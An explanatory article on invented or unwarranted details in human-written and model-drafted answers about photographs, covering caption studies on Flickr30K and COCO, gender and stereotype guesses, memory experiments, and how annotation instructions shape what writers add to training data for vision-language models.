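# Invented visual details in human-written answers about photographs, and their effect on multimodal training data

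## What is image-grounded instruction data, and what is a hallucinated detail?

Image-grounded instruction data are examples used to train an AI model to answer questions about pictures. Each example contains an image, a question or request about it, and an answer for the model to imitate. People write some of these answers while looking at a photograph, and they sometimes add things the photograph does not show, such as a job, a place, a reason for what is happening, or occasionally an object that is not there. Such an answer usually reads well, and training treats it as correct.

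These examples are used to train vision-language models, which take images and text as input and write text. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, an introductory book on the field, divides these models into three parts. A visual encoder turns the image into a sequence of vectors, often by cutting it into square patches of, for example, 16 by 16 pixels. A language model, the kind of program behind a text chatbot, reads and writes words. A connector lets the language model use the image vectors as it writes. In LLaVA, an early open model presented in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), the connector was only a single matrix that converted the image vectors into vectors of the same size as the language model's word vectors. Recent models have more elaborate connectors, but Clark, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Molmo2*, still describe an encoder joined to a language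 model as the standard design.

### Training on answers, then on preferences

A model trained only on pictures and captions can describe an image but does not reliably do what a user asks. Developers teach it to follow requests through supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to reproduce given answers word by word. The model receives the image, the request and the opening words of the answer, and is adjusted to make the answer's next word more probable. Liu and colleagues scored LLaVA only on predicting the words of each answer and where it ends, with the question serving as context. They trained their chatbot on 58,000 conversations, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 questions that called for reasoning, for a total of 158,000 examples.

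Many developers then train on preference data, which consists of pairs of answers with a judgement of which is better. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) describes one such procedure for images. Annotators compared two model outputs, labelled one "chosen" and the other "rejected", and rated them on a seven-point scale. The developers also let them correct mistakes in the chosen answer because "vision tasks have a low tolerance for inaccuracies". A corrected answer ranked above the chosen one, which ranked above the rejected one. The developers used these rankings to train a reward model, which scores answers. They also used preference pairs to adjust the vision-language model directly, making it more likely to write the chosen answer than the rejected one. *InterMT* (2025), a preference dataset for conversations that mix text and images, has 32,459 human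 annotations, which include scores and written critiques as well as pairwise comparisons.

Supervised fine-tuning remains central to training. In *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni*, NVIDIA (2026) reports seven stages of it, covering images, video, audio and text and totalling about 467 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Reinforcement learning follows, in which the model writes its own answers and is trained to favour the ones that score higher. *LoopVL* (2026), a model from September 2026, used 16.81 billion tokens for supervised fine-tuning and only 6 million for reinforcement learning. About 3% of its fine-tuning tokens come from a mixture that the LLaVA project assembled years earlier, so old answers are still being used in training.

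### What a record contains and who writes the answer

*Molmo and PixMo* (Deitke, Clark and colleagues, 2024) includes an example record with a photo of a doughnut, a question about what kind of doughnut it is, and an answer. The answer describes what appears to be a cinnamon sugar doughnut with a tan colour and a "slightly spicy" flavour. The photo shows the colour but not the flavour. Nothing in the record marks this difference, and the model is given the whole answer to imitate.

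The writer of that block may be a crowd worker who is paid a little for each quick reply. *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People* (Huh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses a sample of 600 questions from VizWiz, a collection of photos and questions from blind people. Crowd workers' answers to these questions average 1.7 words. Huh and colleagues hired 20 people with experience of describing images for blind users to answer the same questions, and encouraged them to write in detail. These describers spent an average of 3.9 minutes on a question and wrote an average of 41 words. Their answers were collected to be studied and scored, not to train a model, but the contrast also holds for training data, because a longer answer makes more claims, each of which can be wrong. For questions that VizWiz had marked as unanswerable, 56% of the describers' answers included a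 statement that they could not tell, sometimes with a tentative guess.

A language model may write the answer instead, sometimes without seeing the picture. For LLaVA, Liu and colleagues gave a text-only version of GPT-4 several human-written captions of each photo and a list of the objects in it with their positions, and asked it to write as if it were looking at the image. In their example, people stand around a black car with suitcases. One caption says the car is "being packed for a trip", and GPT-4's description also mentions the trip. A human writer's reasonable inference about purpose thus became part of a machine-written training answer. In *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) criticize such machine-written instruction data for tending to be long and to mention objects, activities or relationships that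 the image lacks. They also used GPT-4 to generate their replacement data, and ten expert annotators who checked 500 examples found 85% of the answers acceptable.

Much instruction data falls between these cases, with a model drafting and a person editing. Llama 3's annotators could start from a model's output and revise it. For one part of PixMo, the dataset behind the Molmo models, an annotator picked an image and wrote a question. A language model that could not see the image then answered using a machine-written caption and text that a separate program had extracted from the image. The annotator accepted the answer or explained what was wrong and asked for another. Deitke and colleagues collected 162,000 question-answer pairs this way. *Molmo2* applies a similar method to video, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 writing the first draft, and describes the resulting 140,000 pairs as "human-authored".

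That label may be misleading because, although a person chose the question and approved the answer, a model may have written all of it. Approving a plausible sentence is a different task from writing one, so an error rate for captions that people typed themselves may not apply to answers that people only checked.

### What counts as a hallucinated detail

A hallucinated detail, or invented detail, is a statement presented as true of an image that the image contradicts or does not support. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition for a collection of 20,000 answers about images in four languages. Models wrote 18,400 of the answers, and the other 1,600 come from people who inserted mistakes on purpose, so the collection does not show how often people make such mistakes by accident. Its annotation rules are still useful because they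 had to work for about four dozen annotators.

The words "presented as true" exclude fiction that the user asked for. One machine-written PixMo record contains a request for the model to imagine being a baker who has just made the Nutella bread in the photo. The answer mentions pride and the smell of warm chocolate. A photo can't show a smell, but the answer isn't misleading because the request called for imagined details.

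Omission is a different fault from hallucination, because an answer that leaves out half the scene may be unhelpful, but everything in it can still be true. Mickus and colleagues make the same distinction by asking whether an answer is correct about the image, not whether it covers everything in it.

Misreadings are harder to classify. If a sign reads STOP and the answer gives it as SHOP, the image contradicts the answer, so the definition applies. Mickus and colleagues count both misread text and wrong counts as hallucinations, but give each its own label and reserve "invention" for things that are absent from the image. The distinction is useful because the errors have different causes. Someone who misreads a sign was looking at it, while someone who mentions a sign that isn't there was drawing on something other than the picture, so better eyesight would not have prevented the error.

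The definition excludes matters of taste. "The loaves look delicious" is an opinion, and inspecting the photo can't settle it. The definition also excludes complaints about length or relevance, though some researchers include them. *Reasoning Matters* (2026), a paper on reducing hallucination in models, lists unnecessary or irrelevant statements as a form of hallucination in its instructions for an automatic judge of model-written answers. That seems a mistake, because a count that combines false statements with true but unnecessary ones doesn't show how common either kind is.

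### A worked example

In this constructed example, a photo shows a woman in an apron outdoors, behind a table of bread. The whole table and the ground around it are in view. The table holds only loaves, and there are no signs, prices, customers or other stalls. The request is "What is happening in this picture?" and the written answer is, "A baker is selling bread she baked this morning at a farmers' market to raise money for a school, with a cash box beside her."

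Splitting such an answer into propositions, or separately checkable claims, makes it easier to check. This sentence contains nine propositions.

| Proposition | Mark | What the photo offers |
|---|---|---|
| There is a woman | Visible | She stands in plain view |
| There is bread | Visible | Loaves on the table |
| She is a baker | Guessed (occupation) | An apron, which sellers and volunteers also wear |
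| She baked this bread herself | Guessed (occupation) | Nothing about who baked it |
| The baking took place this morning | Guessed (time) | Nothing about when |
| The place is a farmers' market | Guessed (setting) | One table outdoors |
| The bread is for sale | Guessed (purpose) | A display of loaves, but no prices or money |
| The money will go to a school | Guessed (purpose) | Nothing about a school |
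| There is a cash box beside her | Invented | A clear view of the place, and no box |

The photograph supports two of the answer's claims, six are guesses and one is invented. The answer omits the apron, the table and the outdoor setting, but omissions do not count as errors.

The line between a guess and an invention is less firm than the table suggests. "Baker" is based on the apron and the bread, but nothing in the photo suggests the school, which could fairly be called invented too. It is classed as a guess because a stall that raises money for a school may look exactly like this one, so the photo can't rule it out. The photo does contradict the cash box, because it clearly shows the spot where the box should be. If the photographer had cropped the picture at the woman's elbow, the same claim about the box would be unsupported rather than contradicted.

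The number of hallucinated details in the sentence depends on the rule used to count them. *SAVAA* (2026), another paper on reducing hallucination, uses GPT-5-mini to mark words in model-written answers only where the image gives strong evidence against them. Under that rule, the cash box is the only error. The judge in *Reasoning Matters* labels each claim as supported, not supported or contradicted, and counts assumptions about intent or identity as hallucinations, so seven of the nine claims are errors. The definition above also gives seven, because the writer stated all six guesses as facts.

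Mickus and colleagues gave their human annotators a more flexible rule. Annotators were to mark "teacher" in "The man is a teacher" as an error unless the image made it very clear, for instance because he was standing in front of a class. They were to mark "a beach in Thailand" for an ordinary tropical beach, but accept "a street in Paris" if the Eiffel Tower was in the background. By that standard, "this morning" and the school are errors, and "baker" depends on whether an apron and a table of bread are strong enough evidence. Careful readers disagree about guesses like these, which Emiel van Miltenburg calls unwarranted inferences. A hedge, meaning wording that marks a statement as a guess, such as "it looks like", would also affect the judgment.

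### Why this belongs to alignment

Alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, and most people intend them to tell the truth. In supervised fine-tuning, the human answer is the model's standard of truthful behaviour. Training does not include a separate check of the photo for a cash box, so if the answer mentions one, mentioning it counts as correct. Preference data can correct the error when an annotator notices it, but they can also preserve it. The Llama 3 developers made some of their preference pairs by having a language model insert mistakes into fine-tuning answers and treating the original as the better of the two. An original that invented a cash box would still have been marked as better. These errors harm users who cannot check the answers. Liu, Lin and colleagues worry about people who rely on convincing answers in fields they do not know. Blind users face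 a more basic difficulty. In the evaluation by Huh and colleagues, blind and low-vision participants tended to find incorrect answers more plausible than sighted participants did.

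## What do people invent when they write about photographs?

Most of the evidence on this question comes from captions that crowd workers wrote for collections of photographs, not from answers to requests. One early collection, Flickr8K, has five such captions for each of 8,092 photos from the photo-sharing site Flickr. In *Framing Image Description as a Ranking Task*, Hodosh, Young and Hockenmaier (2013) explain that they paid workers instead of using the captions photographers had already posted because photographers tend to write what a viewer can't see, such as a name or the occasion. In a sample of 100 photographers' captions from another collection, 67 gave information that was not in the image. The paid workers knew nothing about the circumstances of a photo, so Hodosh and colleagues concluded that their captions "focus only on the information that can be obtained from the image alone".

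They did not test this conclusion, and their own group had already seen evidence against it. *Collecting Image Annotations Using Amazon's Mechanical Turk* (Rashtchian, Young and colleagues, 2010) describes an earlier trial with other photos in which some captions were "speculative". One worker wrote that a dog "is not very happy next to the dumpster". The group then gave writers an entry test, with 15 questions on spelling, 15 on grammar and 10 on choosing the better of two captions. Captions improved, and a majority of three expert raters accepted over 97% of a sample, but the experts were rating the English. When the group paid other workers to check captions from the trial, it did not show them the photos, so they could catch misspellings such as "eatting" but could not check whether a detail was invented.

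The builders of Flickr30K, the larger collection that includes Flickr8K, told workers not to make "unfounded assumptions about what is occurring" and to mention only things that appear in the image (quoted in van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen, 2018, *Talking about other people*). Workers who speculated were going against their instructions, though a short list of rules leaves plenty of room to disagree about which assumptions are unfounded.

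### Six kinds of unwarranted inference

Van Miltenburg (2016), in *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset*, looked through part of the dataset and found many captions that went beyond the photo. His main example is image 8063007, which shows a blond young woman and a bald man with crossed arms, standing indoors and looking at each other. One of the five captions says roughly that. In another, a boss is scolding a worker "in a stern lecture". A third has a manager talking to an employee about job performance, a fourth has the woman's boss criticizing her, and the fifth calls the two "Sonic employees", which adds an employer. None of these details could have come from the image alone. The woman is explicitly the subordinate in two of the captions and the boss in none.

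Van Miltenburg sorted the unwarranted inferences he found into six categories.

| Category | What a describer wrote | What the photo leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | A manager is discussing job performance with an employee | What the two people are talking about |
| Ethnicity | A dark-skinned person is African-American | Which country the person comes from |
| Event | People sitting in a gym are watching a game | What they are watching |
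| Goal | A man is fastening his climbing harness to have some fun | Why he is climbing |
| Relation | Older people with children are the parents | Whether they are related |
| Status or occupation | A man in a workshop is a graphic designer | What he does for a living |

Most of the guesses in the made-up sentence about the baker fit this list. "Baker" is an occupation, and selling the bread and raising money for a school are goals. The farmers' market resembles the game in the gym, because in both cases the writer recognizes a kind of place and adds the event that usually happens there. The list has no category for "this morning" or for guesses about where someone took a photo, although "African-American" may imply such a guess. So the list covers invented purposes well but invented settings only in part.

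Van Miltenburg's categories don't cover the cash box, because each concerns an interpretation of people or things that are in the picture, and the cash box was invented. He was looking for the effects of stereotypes, so the absence of invented objects from his list doesn't show that caption writers never invent them.

His list also includes little of what people say about one another. In their 2018 paper, van Miltenburg and colleagues sorted about 3,400 labels for people in Flickr30K into 20 categories. Many of the labels describe things a photo can show, such as hair or clothing, but others include "unemployed", "middle class", "Buddhist" and "extremely drunk". They aimed to show the range of labels, not to check each one against its photo, and some may have had good support. A robe or a shrine can be decent evidence of religion, for example, though unemployment is harder to show in a photo.

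A caption can also reflect a stereotype without containing an invented detail. Van Miltenburg found photos of 504 white babies in Flickr30K, and captions mentioned the skin colour or ethnicity of fewer than 1% of them. Captions mentioned it more often for the 66 Asian and 36 black babies, although the comparison rests on only about a dozen photos whose captions mentioned it at all. "A black baby" may be true of the image, but the bias lies in what the writer thinks is worth mentioning. Otterbacher, Barlas and colleagues (2019), in *How Do We Talk about Other People?*, found a similar effect under more controlled conditions. They showed workers portraits of men and women of various races, all in the same pose and wearing a grey T-shirt, and asked for ten descriptive labels. The kinds of things workers mentioned often differed with the person's gender and race. Checking each statement against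 the photo would not reveal this bias, because every statement could be true.

### The same guesses in three languages

The captions for image 8063007 might reflect the habits of one group of English-speaking workers. Van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen (2017), in *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions*, examined this by comparing English, German and Dutch captions for the same 1,014 Flickr30K photos, with five captions per photo in each language. They collected the Dutch captions themselves and based the task on the template used for the other two languages, so that differences in the instructions would not explain differences in the captions.

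They also found unwarranted inferences throughout the Dutch and German captions. Workers often took a woman with an infant to be the mother, and workers in all three languages suggested that an older woman in one photo was a grandmother. Some guesses were much odder. A German worker described two flight attendants in trouser suits as lesbians.

The comparison also included an invented setting. One photo shows a man sitting by a pond in the Tuileries Garden in Paris, with an obelisk and the Arc de Triomphe in the background. An American worker placed the scene at the Washington Monument, which is also an obelisk, while a Dutch worker correctly named the garden. Both workers drew on outside knowledge, so a rule against using it would have removed the correct caption along with the false one.

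Van Miltenburg found his examples in both studies by inspecting captions, and neither study measured how often workers speculate. The 2017 study counted captions that mention something absent, such as "without a T-shirt", and found 11 in Dutch, 20 in German and 27 in English. It gives no count for unwarranted inferences, so it supports the claim that the same kinds of guess occur in all three languages, but not that they are equally common. The three languages are closely related and the workers came from Western countries, so workers elsewhere may make different guesses.

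### Gender without visible evidence

Several researchers have counted guesses about gender, which is not one of the six categories. *REVISE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) presents a program that searches image collections for biases. One of its checks looks for people whose gender a viewer probably can't tell, either because they cover fewer than 1,000 pixels (about 32 by 32) or because automatic face detection finds no face.

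Wang and colleagues applied this check to COCO, a large collection of everyday photos, most of which have five captions by crowd workers. Of the COCO images with such a person, 77% were labeled "male". An image got this label if at least one caption contained the word "man" and none mentioned a woman, so one writer's guess could decide the label even if the other four wrote "person". In OpenImages, where the labels come from annotations of individual people rather than captions, the figure was 69% in a random subset of 100,000 images.

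The imbalance varied with the scene. Annotators chose "male" 2.9 times as often as "female" for unidentifiable people in sports fields and parks and 4.5 times as often in outdoor transport scenes, but only 1.2 times as often in shopping and dining scenes. Wang and colleagues conclude that annotators treat male as the default and also take cues from the surroundings.

The 77% probably overstates the default to male, and it is not an error rate, because many of the people labelled male may well be men. Even a correct guess, though, is unsupported by the image. COCO also contains more men than women. *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (2021) reports that new annotators judged 47.4% of the COCO images they examined to be male and 21.0% female, based on the largest person in each. Among images with one clear gender, that makes about 69% male, not far below 77%. The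 missing-face test is also broad, since someone photographed from behind can fail it even when their gender is easy to identify. Bhargava (2019), in *Exposing and Correcting the Gender Bias in Image Captioning Datasets and Models*, could not detect faces in most COCO images with a different program, and notes that a person's whole body may reveal a gender that the face does not.

Other checks compare the captions with fresh human judgments. Earlier researchers had used captions to assign a gender to 5,413 COCO images. The 2021 paper found that 32.3% of these images could not be reliably labelled with one gender, though that figure includes images of several people of different genders, where the captions may have been accurate about one of them. In *Mitigating Gender Bias in Captioning Systems* (2020), three evaluators checked 400 images with caption-based labels and, by majority vote, confirmed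 92% of the labels for women and 95% of those for men. They could not tell the gender in some of the remaining images, where the paper attributes the caption writers' choices to context or stereotypes. Most gendered words in COCO captions are therefore probably right, and unsupported ones seem to be concentrated in images where the person is small, covered up or turned away.

### Why shared guesses are worse than random slips

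Bhargava's examples from COCO show two ways caption writers handle photos that don't reveal a person's gender. In one photo, a snowboarder is too small and too well covered for anyone to tell their gender. Two captions describe a woman, two describe a man, and one gives no gender. In another photo, a blurry figure is doing a wheelie on a motorcycle. Three captions use "man", two use "person" and none uses "woman", though nothing in the image rules out a woman. Anyone using the data can tell that somebody guessed the snowboarder's gender, because the captions contradict each other, but can't tell this from the motorcyclist's captions. A majority vote would leave the snowboarder's gender undecided and record the motorcyclist as a man.

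Majority voting works when people make mistakes independently. Suppose five people describe each photo, and each has a one-in-five chance of making a particular mistake. If their mistakes are independent, a majority will make it on about 6% of photos, or on fewer than 0.1% with 25 describers. But if one photo in five prompts the same wrong guess in everybody, the majority will be wrong on 20% of photos, however many people describe them, even though each person is wrong just as often as before. Real guesses fall between these extremes, since two of the motorcyclist's five describers wrote "person". However, *Fairness in AI Systems* (2023) presents selected COCO photos of people whose gender the image does not reveal, and in each of them all four annotators whose captions it examined wrote "man".

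Conflicting guesses are also much easier to count than shared ones. Bhargava selected the COCO training images in which every caption describes a single person with one word from her lists of male, female and neutral terms. In 615 of them, at least one caption described the person as male and another as female. In 8,070, all five captions agreed on a gender. Some unknown number of these agreements are shared guesses, and to find them someone would have to look at the photos again and ignore the captions.

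Caption writers seem to mistake women for men more readily than the reverse, so the visible conflicts between captions are not entirely random either. Where four captions agree and one differs, Bhargava assumes that the four are right. On that assumption, 77 images of women had one caption that called the woman male, while 47 images of men had one that called the man female, even though COCO has far fewer images of women.

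Rashtchian and colleagues, who built one of the early collections, objected to speculative captions partly because future research would need "accurate and consistent" ones. Van Miltenburg replied that inconsistency was not the problem, because stereotypes may be common enough to make the captions "consistently biased". Removing captions that disagree with the rest would delete the German worker's remark about the flight attendants and keep the references to the grandmother. For image 8063007, where four of the five writers referred to the workplace, this might even remove the only caption that kept to what the photo shows.

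Asking writers how sure they are may not help much. Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, had five annotators judge whether Flickr30K photos supported, contradicted or left open 225 given statements. The annotators did not write captions, and the researchers deliberately chose statements that an original caption neither confirmed nor ruled out. All five annotators agreed on only 92 photos. Their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 6, was 5.41 for those photos and 4.76 for photos where they split three to two. Annotators who disagreed were often fairly sure of themselves, so a confident writer may still be guessing.

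Letting workers see each other's answers can strengthen shared stereotypes. In *Social Cues, Social Biases*, Otterbacher asked crowd workers to describe images of people and found stereotyped patterns, which grew stronger when the workers also saw an image's popular tags. Keeping writers apart avoids that effect but can't remove the expectations they already have. Image-grounded instruction data with a single answer per request has the same problem. A reviewer replaces the vote, and a reviewer who also assumes that the motorcyclist is a man will approve an answer that says so.

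Van Miltenburg suggested in 2016 that captions from several cultures might reduce the influence of any one country's assumptions. A comparison he and his colleagues published a year later offers some support for this when the error comes from unfamiliarity. At least one Dutch worker called the game rugby in each of the seven photos of American football, a mistake that American captions could correct. The Dutch caption that named the Tuileries could likewise correct the American one. Captions in other languages could not correct the guess about the older woman, because workers in all three languages had made it.

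## Why do people write what the photograph does not show?

Caption writers in three languages made the same guesses about mothers and grandmothers, which individual carelessness can't explain. Researchers have proposed four causes that would affect many people at once: expectations about a scene, questions that take something for granted, the way a writing task is set up, and pictures that are hard to make out. Experiments support the first two, but most tested people's memory of a scene they could no longer see. Support for the other two comes mainly from what researchers infer from captions and instructions. None of these studies examined people writing answers for image-grounded instruction data.

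### Expectations about the scene

In 1981 the psychologists Brewer and Treyens arranged a room as a graduate student's office without any books, let people spend time in it, and later asked what it had contained. *Reconstruction from Memory in Naturalistic Environments* (Steyvers and Hemmer, 2012) reports that 30% recalled books, which most offices contain. Expectation also seemed to help people recall objects that were there. 90% of participants recalled a typewriter, which suited an office of the time, but only 50% recalled a skull. Brewer and Treyens cautioned that some people may have reported the typewriter because offices have one, not because they remembered it.

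These people were no longer in the room, whereas annotators have the picture in front of them. The difference matters because false memories increase with time. *Recollections of things schematic* (2001), a later experiment with a similar office, tested some participants in the same session and others after 48 hours. False "remember" judgments, in which people feel that they recollect seeing an object that was absent, were much more common after the delay.

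Steyvers and Hemmer also asked one group to name the objects in 25 photos, including one of the 1981 office, while looking at each photo. Three people wrote "book" for the office, or about one in seven if as many people saw this photo as saw one of the street scenes (22). The office contained things that looked like books, so expectation probably made them easier to misread. Expectation alone had no such effect on the street scene. A separate group, who saw no picture, mentioned trees when naming things they would expect in an urban scene. The photo had no trees, and nobody looking at it named one.

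These two examples do not show how often people make such mistakes. Steyvers and Hemmer treated the viewers' lists as the record of what each photo contained, so they could recognize "book" as a mistake only because they already knew the books were missing.

They also show that expectation is usually right, which would explain why people rely on it. They scored the lists from people who had seen no picture as if the lists were memories of a particular photo. The first object on the list was correct 85% of the time, and after 16 guesses more than 55% of the objects were still correct. When other people studied unaltered photos and then recalled them, 9% of the expected objects they named were absent from the photos, compared with 18% of the unexpected ones. The risk of error was greater when a photo lacked something typical. One dining room had no tablecloth, and 19% of participants recalled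 one.

An annotator who fills in the objects usually found in a scene will be right most of the time. *VQA* (2015), a large collection of questions and short answers about images, had some workers answer without seeing the image, partly to measure how well they could answer from common sense alone.

### Does a warning help?

In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) tested people with the picture in view, and also whether a warning helps. They used an image generator to make 554 pairs of realistic pictures. One picture in each pair is ordinary, and the other has the wrong number of some part, such as a giraffe with five heads or a car with six wheels. For each picture, 25 annotators had at most 25 seconds to choose one of four counts, which always included the usual number and the number shown. The majority's choice became the human answer.

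| Pictures | Correct without the warning | Correct with the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.9% | Little change |
| Altered | 97.5% | 97.8% |

A separate group of annotators read a warning that some images were altered, which ended with "Count only what you actually see." The gain on altered pictures was about two out of 554. Alzahrani and colleagues conclude that people already count from the image and don't need the reminder. That seems right for this task, but the experiment provides less evidence about warnings in general than readers might infer from the numbers.

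One reason is that the warning had little room to help, since the majority was wrong on only about 14 altered pictures without it. Majority voting also hides individual mistakes. If errors are independent, a majority of 25 annotators is right on about 98% of the pictures even when each annotator is wrong on 30%. Finally, all the annotators had to pass a counting test to qualify for the study, and six of its ten pictures were altered, including a three-legged cat and a dog with two tails. That test gave even the annotators who got no warning a strong hint, and probably made them less likely to assume that an animal had the usual number of legs.

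The task also differs greatly from open-ended writing. The question named the part to look at, the part was clearly visible, and the right number was on the screen. A caption writer, who gets no such question, chooses what to mention and can mention a cash box on the ground without ever checking for one. So *CounterCount* is good evidence that people report what they see when a question directs them to it, but it doesn't show how a warning affects someone writing a description.

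Flickr30K's caption writers were warned not to speculate, and many did anyway. But every writer got the same instructions, so there is no way to tell how many guesses the warning prevented.

### Questions that take something for granted

Someone who asks "What is he waiting for?" assumes that the man is waiting, though the photo may only show him standing. Such an assumption is called a presupposition, and accepting it is the easiest way to answer the question.

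The best-known experiments on this come from research on eyewitnesses. Loftus (1975), in *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report*, showed 150 students a short video of a car accident. The video contained no barn, but she asked half of the students how fast a white sports car was going "when it passed the barn while traveling along the country road". She asked the other half the same question without mentioning a barn. A week later she asked everyone whether they had seen one. Of those whose question had mentioned it, 17.3% (about 13 people) said yes, compared with 2.7% (about 2 people) of the others.

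Loftus ran another experiment to check whether hearing the word "barn" could have been enough. Three groups of 50 students watched a film that ends with a car hitting a baby carriage. One group answered direct questions about five things that were not in the film, such as "Did you see a school bus in the film?" Another group answered questions that presupposed those things, such as "Did you see the children getting on the school bus?" The third group got neither kind of question. A week later, all three groups answered the direct questions.

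| Earlier questions | Said they had seen the absent things |
|---|---|
| None about them | 8.4% |
| Asked whether they were there | 15.6% |
| Presupposed that they were there | 29.2% |

Merely asking about something raised false reports somewhat, and presupposing it raised them much more.

As with the office, these students were answering from memory, and Loftus argues that the question added the barn to their memory. An annotator can look at the photo again and see that there is no barn, so for objects, the effect on annotators is probably much weaker than the one she measured.

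Purposes are different, because if the photo doesn't show why the man is standing there, looking again won't help. Loftus describes an experiment by Harris that is closer to this situation. Harris asked some people "How tall was the basketball player?" and others "How short was the basketball player?", and the average guesses were about 79 and 69 inches. The participants were guessing rather than recalling a player they had seen, so the wording could influence them without first changing a memory.

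There is little evidence from people answering with a photo in view. *Why Did the Chicken Cross the Road?* (2022) examines ambiguous questions about images, including "Where is the white wine bottle?" One person answered "not visible" and another "empty". The first rejected the question's presupposition, while the second apparently accepted it without giving a location. This is a single example, which the paper uses to illustrate visual uncertainty. The paper reports such uncertainty especially in questions about events, because a still image captures them poorly.

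People naturally ask some questions that can't be answered from the picture. *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (2021) gives the example of someone asking about a photo of a picnic, "Who are these people?" A friend of the photographer might know, but a crowd worker can't find out. The way questions are collected may make such questions more common. Question writers for *VQA* were told that a robot already knew the answers to earlier questions about the same image, so that they would ask something different. Once others have asked about the obvious things, people may be more likely to ask about something the photo doesn't show, though this is a guess about the instructions' effect.

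### The writing task

Flickr30K's caption writers saw the photos without their original context. Van Miltenburg (2017), in *Pragmatic descriptions of perceptual stimuli*, argues that writers have to work out a new context for each picture from their general knowledge, and that they speculate when they do this. In one photo, three police officers stand around a person in a grey sweatshirt, and two writers described an arrest. The person may just as well have fallen, and the officers may be helping them up.

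The writers also didn't know who would read the captions or what the captions were for. Van Miltenburg finds their speculation puzzling, because people normally try to say only what is true, and these writers had explicit instructions not to speculate. He suggests that they were trying to be helpful and, not knowing which information mattered, gave as much as they could. He planned to test this by telling new writers how their descriptions would be used, and he expected shorter and more uniform captions. This was a research proposal, so neither the explanation nor the prediction had been tested yet.

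There is better evidence that instructions affect how people write. Van Miltenburg cites an experiment by Baltaretu and Castro Ferreira in which people described something in a picture so that another player could find it. Some were told to be fast, some to be creative, and some to be clear and thorough. For the same animal, the fast instruction produced "Jumping monkey" and the thorough one "Small monkey with a very long tail". The instructions changed the length of the descriptions and the number of adjectives. As van Miltenburg reports it, the experiment was about style and doesn't show whether any instruction made people more accurate.

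*Captioning Images Taken by People Who Are Blind* (2020) describes a captioning task in which workers did know who the captions were for. They were asked to describe everything that might be "important to a person who is blind", which gave them a reason to include some details and leave out others. They could also press a button if an image was too poor to describe. But they were told not to mention problems with image quality, which could encourage guessing. When a label is too blurred to read, a worker who can't say so has to leave it out or guess the text.

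The required answer format can also keep workers from expressing doubt. *VQA* asked for "a brief phrase and not a complete sentence", which leaves little room for a hedge. *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (2018) used the same format to collect ten answers to each of 31,173 questions asked by blind people, but added two replies: "Unanswerable", and "Unsuitable Image" for photos that were too dark, too bright or too blurred. These replies give workers an approved alternative to guessing. Without them, workers can sometimes come up with their own, such as "not visible", but they may reasonably doubt that it will be accepted.

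Comparing VizWiz with *VQA* can't show how many guesses the two replies prevented, because the photos and questions differ too. The replies also apply only to a question as a whole. Someone writing a paragraph about the woman with the bread needs to be able to describe her and the loaves, and then say that the photo doesn't show who baked them. The experienced describers whom Huh and colleagues hired often did something like this, but not always.

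Minimum lengths could cause errors for a related reason. In Steyvers and Hemmer's memory experiment, people could stop listing objects whenever they liked. They named an average of 7.75 objects after seeing a photo for two seconds and 10.05 after ten seconds, and about 90% were correct in both cases. Mistakes tended to come later in the lists, so people seem to name the objects they are sure of first and stop when they become less sure. A task that makes them continue would collect more doubtful objects. However, this is an inference from a memory test, and someone who can see the photo could reach the minimum by adding true details, such as the colour of the tablecloth.

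Fear of rejection is the explanation with the weakest support. Crowd workers depend on someone accepting their work, and "two people standing indoors" may look lazy next to a caption about a boss and an employee. It is plausible that some workers add a story for this reason, but that is an inference from their incentives, not a finding. The same incentives could also lead workers to paste in machine-written text, where invented details would have different causes.

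### Unfamiliar places and unclear images

People may have to name things they can't identify. The Dutch workers who mistook American football for rugby chose the nearest thing they knew. Van Miltenburg mentions a similar pattern in a collection of 2,133 sounds, where many participants speculated about the source when a sound was hard to recognize. The gender guesses that Wang and colleagues counted in COCO also concerned people who were small or had no detectable face. These findings fit the idea that people guess more when the evidence is weak, but none of this work compares descriptions of the same thing when it is clear and when it is unclear.

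*A Pipeline for Creative Visual Storytelling* (Lukin, Hobbs and Voss, 2018) shows how a misreading can affect later answers. Ten annotators saw low-quality images that a robot had taken inside an unfinished building. For each image, they listed the objects and explained what the space was for, and from the second image on they also wrote a story about what had happened there. One annotator described a suitcase in the second image as "what may be a paper shredder", then cited signs of work with paper and computers as evidence about the building. After the third image, the same annotator concluded that people were using the building for cooking, eating and "basic office work". The first image did show a computer, so the supposed shredder wasn't the only basis for this conclusion, but the annotator no longer expressed the earlier uncertainty.

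Another annotator became more certain without misreading anything. After two images, the annotator wrote, "I think this person was hiding out here". After the third, the annotator wrote that someone was "definitely living here" and joked that they might be lactose intolerant because there was no milk. The change from "I think" to "definitely" shows how a writer can start stating a guess as fact as the text gets longer.

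Lukin and colleagues report that all ten annotators showed how confident they were without being told to. That is encouraging, but the study can't show how often unclear images lead people to invent details. It was a small pilot, one of the annotators had designed it, and all of them knew the place to some degree. They were also asked what may have happened, which invited them to tell a story.

The experiment by Steyvers and Hemmer suggests that a poor view doesn't necessarily produce more errors. People who saw a photo for two seconds named fewer objects than those who saw it for ten, but were about as accurate. If the same holds for blurred photos, blur does the most harm when the task doesn't let people write less.

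### What better instructions could change

Some of these causes are easy to remove because they are part of the task. Whoever writes the instructions can say who the answer is for, drop any minimum length, allow workers to mention blur, and accept "the photo doesn't show this" as part of a good answer. The arguments for these changes are reasonable, but the size of their effect is still unknown.

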